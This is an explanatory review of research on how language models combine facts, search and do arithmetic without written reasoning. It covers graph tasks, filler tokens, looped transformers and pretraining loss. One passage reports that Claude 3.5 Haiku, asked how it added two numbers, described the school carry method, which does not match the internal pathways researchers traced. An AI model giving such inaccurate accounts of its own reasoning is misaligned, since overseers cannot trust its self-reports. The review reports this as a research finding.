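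The network works backwards from the goal, a method known as *backward chaining*. Its first layer stores the two ends of each link together and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. In each later layer, an attention head finds the link that leads down to the current vertex and adds the vertex above it, so the network can climb five levels in five layers.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output on a different tree. They chose trees that had the same vertex at the height the layer was supposed to have reached. If the head's output represents only that vertex, the swap should make no difference. The network performed nearly as well after the swap for paths of up to five links.

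To handle longer paths, the network also traces segments upward from other vertices in the tree at the same time, using positions whose own tokens are no longer needed. It then joins these segments to the one that ends at the goal. Replacing the stored segments had almost no effect on paths of up to five links but a clear effect on longer ones. This parallel work therefore let the network cover more steps than it had layers.

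When neither method is enough, the network uses a heuristic. Among the vertices directly below its current position, it favours those with further links below them over dead ends.

Backward chaining finds the right path without comparing candidates, because each vertex has only one link leading up. It is closer to composition than to search, with the facts supplied in the prompt. The fallback heuristic comes closest to rating alternatives, but it checks only one property of each possible next vertex, without computing where that vertex leads.

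### How many steps can larger models learn?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) tested much larger models on path-star graphs. The models had to name the first vertex on the correct arm immediately, with no written reasoning. The researchers trained each model on arms of only one length, so that it couldn't learn short problems first and build up to longer ones.

The table gives the longest arm on which each model beat chance. The test was lenient, because a model passed a given length if it beat chance with at least one of five arm counts.

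| Model | How it learned the task | Longest arm |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen 3 32B managed two more steps than the small transformer, although it has 20,000 times as many parameters and extensive pretraining. Extra size helped more with the number of arms. The small transformer could not solve graphs with ten arms even at length three, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved them perfectly.

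The main difficulty seems to be finding the method during training. Models trained directly on arms of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. But models trained on length five went on to beat chance at lengths up to eight, so they were able to carry out the longer procedure. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its limit of three.

This helps reconcile the earlier experiments. Bachmann and Nagarajan in effect gave their models only long problems, and the models failed. Saparov and colleagues mixed short and long problems, and their tiny networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. With short problems in the mix, a network can learn one step of the procedure, which already helps on those problems, and then learn to repeat it.

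Models also had some difficulty carrying out the procedure once they had learned it. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on arms longer than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers named a vertex on the correct arm other than the first one. The model had apparently worked back from the goal but stopped before reaching the centre. Models that wrote out their reasoning learned to trace arms of length 20 after only 20 training updates.

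The small transformer seems to have worked backwards too. When it succeeded on graphs with three or more arms, it attended mostly to the correct arm. With two arms, it attended about equally to both. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have followed one arm forwards and chosen the other if the first didn't end at the goal. That would be a very small search, in which the network tests a candidate and rejects it. But the network also attended equally to both arms on longer graphs, where it failed, so the attention pattern is weak evidence of such a search.

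The experiment does not establish five or seven steps as the limit for language models in general, because it deliberately removed the mixture of easy and hard problems found in ordinary text. GPT-5.4's result is not directly comparable with the others because outsiders cannot fine-tune the model. Xu and colleagues thought the limit was unlikely to disappear suddenly in stronger models. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, did far better than its predecessors on other tests without written reasoning, so its limit on these graphs may be quite different.

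### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic doesn't require search, because a fixed procedure always gives the answer. It is still a useful test of the 2019 argument that training favours compact, general procedures. A language model could learn either such a procedure for subtraction or many partial rules.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use partial rules to do arithmetic. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The answer emerges in the upper half of the network, where about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to produce it. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely.

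Such rules can combine to single out an answer that none of them computes. Suppose a second rule favours numbers ending in 8. Together with the first, it leaves 158, 168 and 178 as the strongest answers. A third rule that favours results between 140 and 165 would put 158 ahead. The network has scored several numbers without ever checking whether adding 68 to any of them makes 226.

The team sorted 91% of the important neurons into recognizable types of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. When the model made a mistake, plenty of rules usually applied, but together they gave the correct answer too little support.

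Nikankin and colleagues found the same mechanism in Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J and Llama 3 70B. The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but it still used the rules instead of a general algorithm. Longer training didn't change the method either. In Pythia, the rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint that was good at it, and they developed gradually from there. By contrast, the small networks that memorized combinations of facts later switched to composing them.

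Claude 3.5 Haiku also splits addition into parts. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it computes "36+59" and found one pathway that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the carry-the-one method taught in school, which does not match the pathways they traced.

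Some of these partial rules are surprisingly general. The features that combine a 6 and a 9 were also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers substituted features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A heuristic can therefore work in contexts that don't resemble a sum, and wide generalization alone is not evidence of search or of a single algorithm.

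In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. This would be a more unified method than the bag of heuristics other researchers describe, but neither involves comparing candidate answers.

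Much smaller networks can learn cleaner procedures. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) studied 44 transformers trained only on addition, subtraction or both, and found precise algorithms that work digit by digit. The difference may come from what the networks train on and how they receive numbers. Llama 3 receives 226 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method depends on.

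## Is size the cause, or the number of sequential steps?

When developers build a larger language model, they usually also add layers, use more and better text, and change how they train it. Any of these changes could explain why the new model combines more facts or looks further ahead. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed, which outsiders can't do with commercial models. Experiments on smaller models suggest that the number of parameters and the number of sequential steps have partly different effects.

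### What a fixed number of layers allows

A standard transformer has the same number of layers however long its prompt is. That is a problem for tasks that need more sequential steps as the input grows, such as working out whether two points in a graph are connected. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can solve this task if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for inputs of every length.

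A logarithm grows slowly, so the depth has to increase only a little. Such shallow networks can be enough because each round of lookups can double the distance covered. Suppose a prompt lists 16 points arranged in a ring, in shuffled order, and gives the point that follows each one. The question is which point comes eight links after point 3. Following one link at a time takes eight lookups in a row. But the network can also work at the positions of all 16 points at once. Each position first stores the next point, then copies whatever that point's own position has stored:

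```
after round 1, each position stores the point 1 link ahead
after round 2, each position stores the point 2 links ahead
after round 3, each position stores the point 4 links ahead
after round 4, each position stores the point 8 links ahead

k links take about 1 + log₂ k rounds
```

The small networks that merged sets of reachable vertices used the same doubling.

This is harder with facts stored in the parameters. The phrase "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" has no token for Stevie Wonder, so no position can look up his mother until the network has identified him. This may be why the networks Yao and colleagues trained on memorized facts needed layers in proportion to the number of hops.

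Written reasoning gets around the limit, since writing 100 tokens takes a 32-layer network through 3,200 layers in sequence.

### Filler tokens add computation but few steps

Filler tokens also give a network more computation, but no extra layers. With 100 filler tokens, the 32-layer network performs 3,200 more layer computations, yet the longest chain of sequential steps is still 32 layers. Attention needs a few more steps to add up a longer input, but these make little difference. If models lacked only sequential steps, filler tokens should hardly help.

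Filler did help Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in the January test of chained facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) compared 13 models on tasks including arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the model had to answer immediately. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came before every answer, including those in the examples.

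| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Change with filler | Multiplication without filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
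| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |

The interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't let researchers write the beginning of a model's answer, so selection effects may distort those three results, including the largest gain in the table.

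On arithmetic, only Claude models and Gemini had large gains, and these models already got at least 30% of the problems right without filler. Most models that scored below 25% gained nothing, perhaps because extra computation helps only a model that already has a workable method. DeepSeek V3.2 doesn't fit this pattern. More of the open models gained on multiplication. The table shows no clear effect of size, but the sizes of most models with large gains aren't public.

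A model that gained nothing from counting as filler might still gain from other filler. Qwen3-235B, for example, got better at counting variables in code when the filler was a list of animals. Opus 4.5 benefited from almost every type of filler the team tried.

Probes give some support to the idea that these models use the filler positions to work on the question in parallel, since they recovered the right answer better from the animal filler than from filler that helped less. But in one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still benefited when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, so the model couldn't have used those positions to work on the question. The team suggests that filler may sometimes help by changing where attention goes or by shifting the answer's position.

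The same paper speculates that filler lets the model search internally, exploring several candidate answers within one pass. After reinforcement learning with filler, Qwen3-235B was more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but a single attempt was hardly more accurate. The paper acknowledges that more varied attempts would be enough to explain this result, and that it has no direct evidence of several candidates being present at once.

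### What a repeated layer is worth

The 2019 paper treated recurrence as a form of capacity and predicted that networks that carry their state forward would be more likely to become optimizers. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token, are the closest test of that idea in language models. They also help separate the effect of size from the effect of sequential steps, because each extra pass adds steps without adding parameters.

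Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small language models that all ran 20 layers per token. The first two layers and the last two ran once. Between them, the network had 16 different layers, eight that ran twice, four that ran four times, or two that ran eight times. The number of steps and the computation per token therefore stayed about the same at a given width, while the number of parameters fell by up to 69%. The team summarized the results as an effective size:

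```
effective size = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

r = number of times the loop runs
```

An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer is as good as adding a new one, and 0 would mean that repetition doesn't help at all. At 0.46, a block that runs four times is equivalent to one with about 1.9 times as many parameters, and a block that runs eight times to one with about 2.6 times as many. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

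Both size and the number of steps matter. Models predicted text better when they had more distinct parameters and the same number of steps, and also when they made more passes with the same number of parameters. The exponent depends on how the model is built and trained. It fell to 0.38 when the training signal reached only the last few passes, and rose to 0.65 when several parallel streams of activations connected the passes.

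Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models were worse than ordinary ones at predicting text and recalling facts for the same training computation, but matched or beat them on reasoning benchmarks. This makes sense if storing facts mainly requires parameters and combining them requires sequential steps. So a low exponent for text prediction may understate how much looping helps with composition or search.

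Several released models use loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and makes 32 passes, and Ouro, which has up to 2.6 billion and makes four. The team's own model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active at a time, and makes two passes. They report that it substantially outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model trained for the same time. However, the two models didn't use the same amount of computation. The team estimates that Loopie's layers do about 42% more arithmetic per token, which they offset by running the hardware more efficiently.

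The public evidence is weaker for commercial models. Press reports about recurrent depth at OpenAI, including one by Gizmodo, don't establish how many times any released model repeats its layers.

### Reusing layers lets networks combine more facts

A looped transformer can send the bridge entity back through the same layers, so it shouldn't need the second copy of each fact that ordinary transformers seem to need. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the design from *Grokked Transformers*, in which 5% of 40,000 invented facts were never combined with other facts during training.

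Ordinary networks with four or eight layers never learned to combine those facts. A four-layer block that ran twice did learn, after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran four times learned after about 2,000.

The eight-layer network often found the bridge entity for these questions but then failed at the second hop. This fits the explanation that its upper layers had never stored the second fact. The failure also shows that depth alone is not enough. The looped network runs four layers twice, so it takes the same number of steps as the eight-layer network with roughly half the layer parameters. It succeeded because it could use the same stored facts at both steps.

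The looped network still needed training on combinations of other facts. It first memorized its training questions, then learned to answer new questions about facts it had practised combining, and only much later learned to answer questions about the remaining 5%. Kohli and colleagues also found that running a network for more passes let it follow longer chains than it had seen in training, although too many passes made its answers worse.

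This advantage may depend on how the loop is arranged. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers and Huginn repeats a block in the middle, so results from later layers can return to earlier ones. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. That adds steps, but a later layer's result never returns to an earlier layer, so Loopie may still need second copies of its facts.

Looping can help even when all the facts are in the prompt. Sesodia and colleagues trained networks to follow up to 15 links around a ring of 16 points. They compared a network that ran the same four layers eight times with one that had 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs succeeded at each learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters.

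| Learning rate | Four layers, run eight times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary network can evidently do the task, but training finds a solution under fewer conditions than it does for the looped one. This is the 2019 paper's reachability problem, and here reusing parameters helped more than adding them. On a ring of 32 points, both kinds of network did poorly. The looped one learned the first six hops in one run out of three and at most one hop in the others, while the ordinary one never learned more than the first hop.

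No network that ran eight or fewer layers in total learned the 16-point task, even though doubling could in principle cover the distance in about four rounds. The theoretical minimum depth can therefore be a poor guide to the depth at which training succeeds.

### Do loops follow one path or explore several?

In the looped network, probes could read successive points on the route a few layers apart, as if the network were moving around the ring. In the ordinary network, on a four-hop problem, probes could read nothing beyond the starting point in the first 25 layers, and then all three intermediate points and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. The researchers also replaced the looped network's activations partway through with activations from a prompt with a different starting point, and confirmed that the network used the substituted activations to reach its answer.

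This is composition rather than search, because a ring has only one way forward. It is also unclear whether looped language models take one reasoning step per pass. Sesodia and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little evidence of this in Huginn.

Loops can produce alternatives if training rewards them. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Depth*, used a puzzle in which five queens already stand on a ten-by-ten board and the network has to add five more so that no two attack each other. Most looped networks learn from the error in their answer after the last pass. In this experiment, the network instead learned from whichever pass came closest to the target solution:

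```
usual training:    error = error after the last pass
Best-of-Depth:     error = smallest error after any pass
```

Because each puzzle had several valid solutions, the network could learn to produce different ones on different passes. Over 64 passes, it produced 91% of the valid solutions on average, compared with 46% for a network trained only on its last answer.

It also found solutions it had never been given. In a similar experiment on colouring graphs, the network trained on only four of the valid solutions for each graph. It found 46% of the remaining solutions, compared with 14% after the usual training. But it had trained on these graphs, so the result doesn't show that it could explore unfamiliar ones equally well.

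The network generated candidates, which is one part of search. A separate program did the other parts, evaluating the candidates and choosing one, by checking which boards were valid. The network may have had some internal sign that a board was right, but Takashiro and colleagues' results don't require one. A further test would be to let the network control when it stops and see whether it stops on valid boards.

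### Holding several candidates at once

A network could also keep several possibilities in a single activation and develop them in parallel, which researchers call *superposition*. The idea has attracted interest because some models can reason by feeding activations back into the first layer instead of writing words, each of which would commit the model to one option.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for this in three kinds of model. They first fed QwQ-32B, an ordinary reasoning model, mixtures of words weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Replacing a mixture with its most likely word barely changed the activations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mixtures were usually close to a single word already. Their average entropy was 0.18, about that of a 95-to-5 split between two words.

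The team then fine-tuned four small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, to reason in activations. The task was to follow links such as "Every dax is a wug" and decide which of two categories a character called Rex belongs to. Its designers intended it to require exploring several paths in parallel. The models scored between 93% and 100%, and removing all the reasoning steps lowered their accuracy by at most one percentage point. The models had found the answer before the reasoning steps began and then carried it through them.

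Only small networks trained from scratch showed signs of superposition. Their activations represented the correct next step alongside other possible steps. These networks also depended on the extra computation. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with it and 13.8% without it.

In these networks, greater width improved accuracy much more than greater depth did on tasks that need parallel exploration. Size could therefore help a model search without more steps, since a wider activation has room for more candidates. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues doubt that larger models would learn to use that room without training that encourages it. They suggest that ordinary next-token training teaches models to commit to a single word in their last layers. That doesn't rule out a brief comparison of candidates, such as "rabbit" and "habit", in earlier layers.

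### Better trained is not the same as larger

Outside these controlled experiments, researchers often use base-model loss to compare how well models have learned from their training text. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Making a model larger can lower its loss, but so can better training text or a better training method.

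These other improvements can be large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public datasets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the 2025 combination needs about 1/44 of the computation that the 2019 combination did. The effect of data may be smaller in commercial models, which have more capacity to spare for low-quality text.

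In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct token went from rising about 2% a year to rising about 17% a year.

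Steady growth in size would not normally produce such a sudden change. In the ordinary models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained, halving the part of the loss due to limited size would take about 16 times as many parameters, so each further improvement requires adding more parameters than the last. OpenAI must have scaled up abruptly, improved its training, or both. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for both, suggesting that OpenAI fixed long-standing pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research and then trained several larger models. The trend may also be less sharp than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between models.

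Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models reason better without written steps as base-model loss falls, and also after some changes to architecture. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may be an example. In the filler comparison, with neither filler nor written reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, after changing little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But comparing two models can't show whether the lower loss caused the improvement, and their sizes aren't public.

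Loss also doesn't reflect later training, such as reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that among open reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-model frontier. Some of that later progress comes from models using written reasoning better, which adds sequential steps when the model runs without adding parameters.

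GPT-6 Astra's success on four- and five-hop questions therefore has several possible causes. It came while OpenAI's loss was falling rapidly, and if the press reports are right, Astra also repeats some of its layers. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which would show how much of the fall came from using more computation. To isolate the effect of size, OpenAI would also have to publish each model's parameter count, training data and number of passes through its layers.
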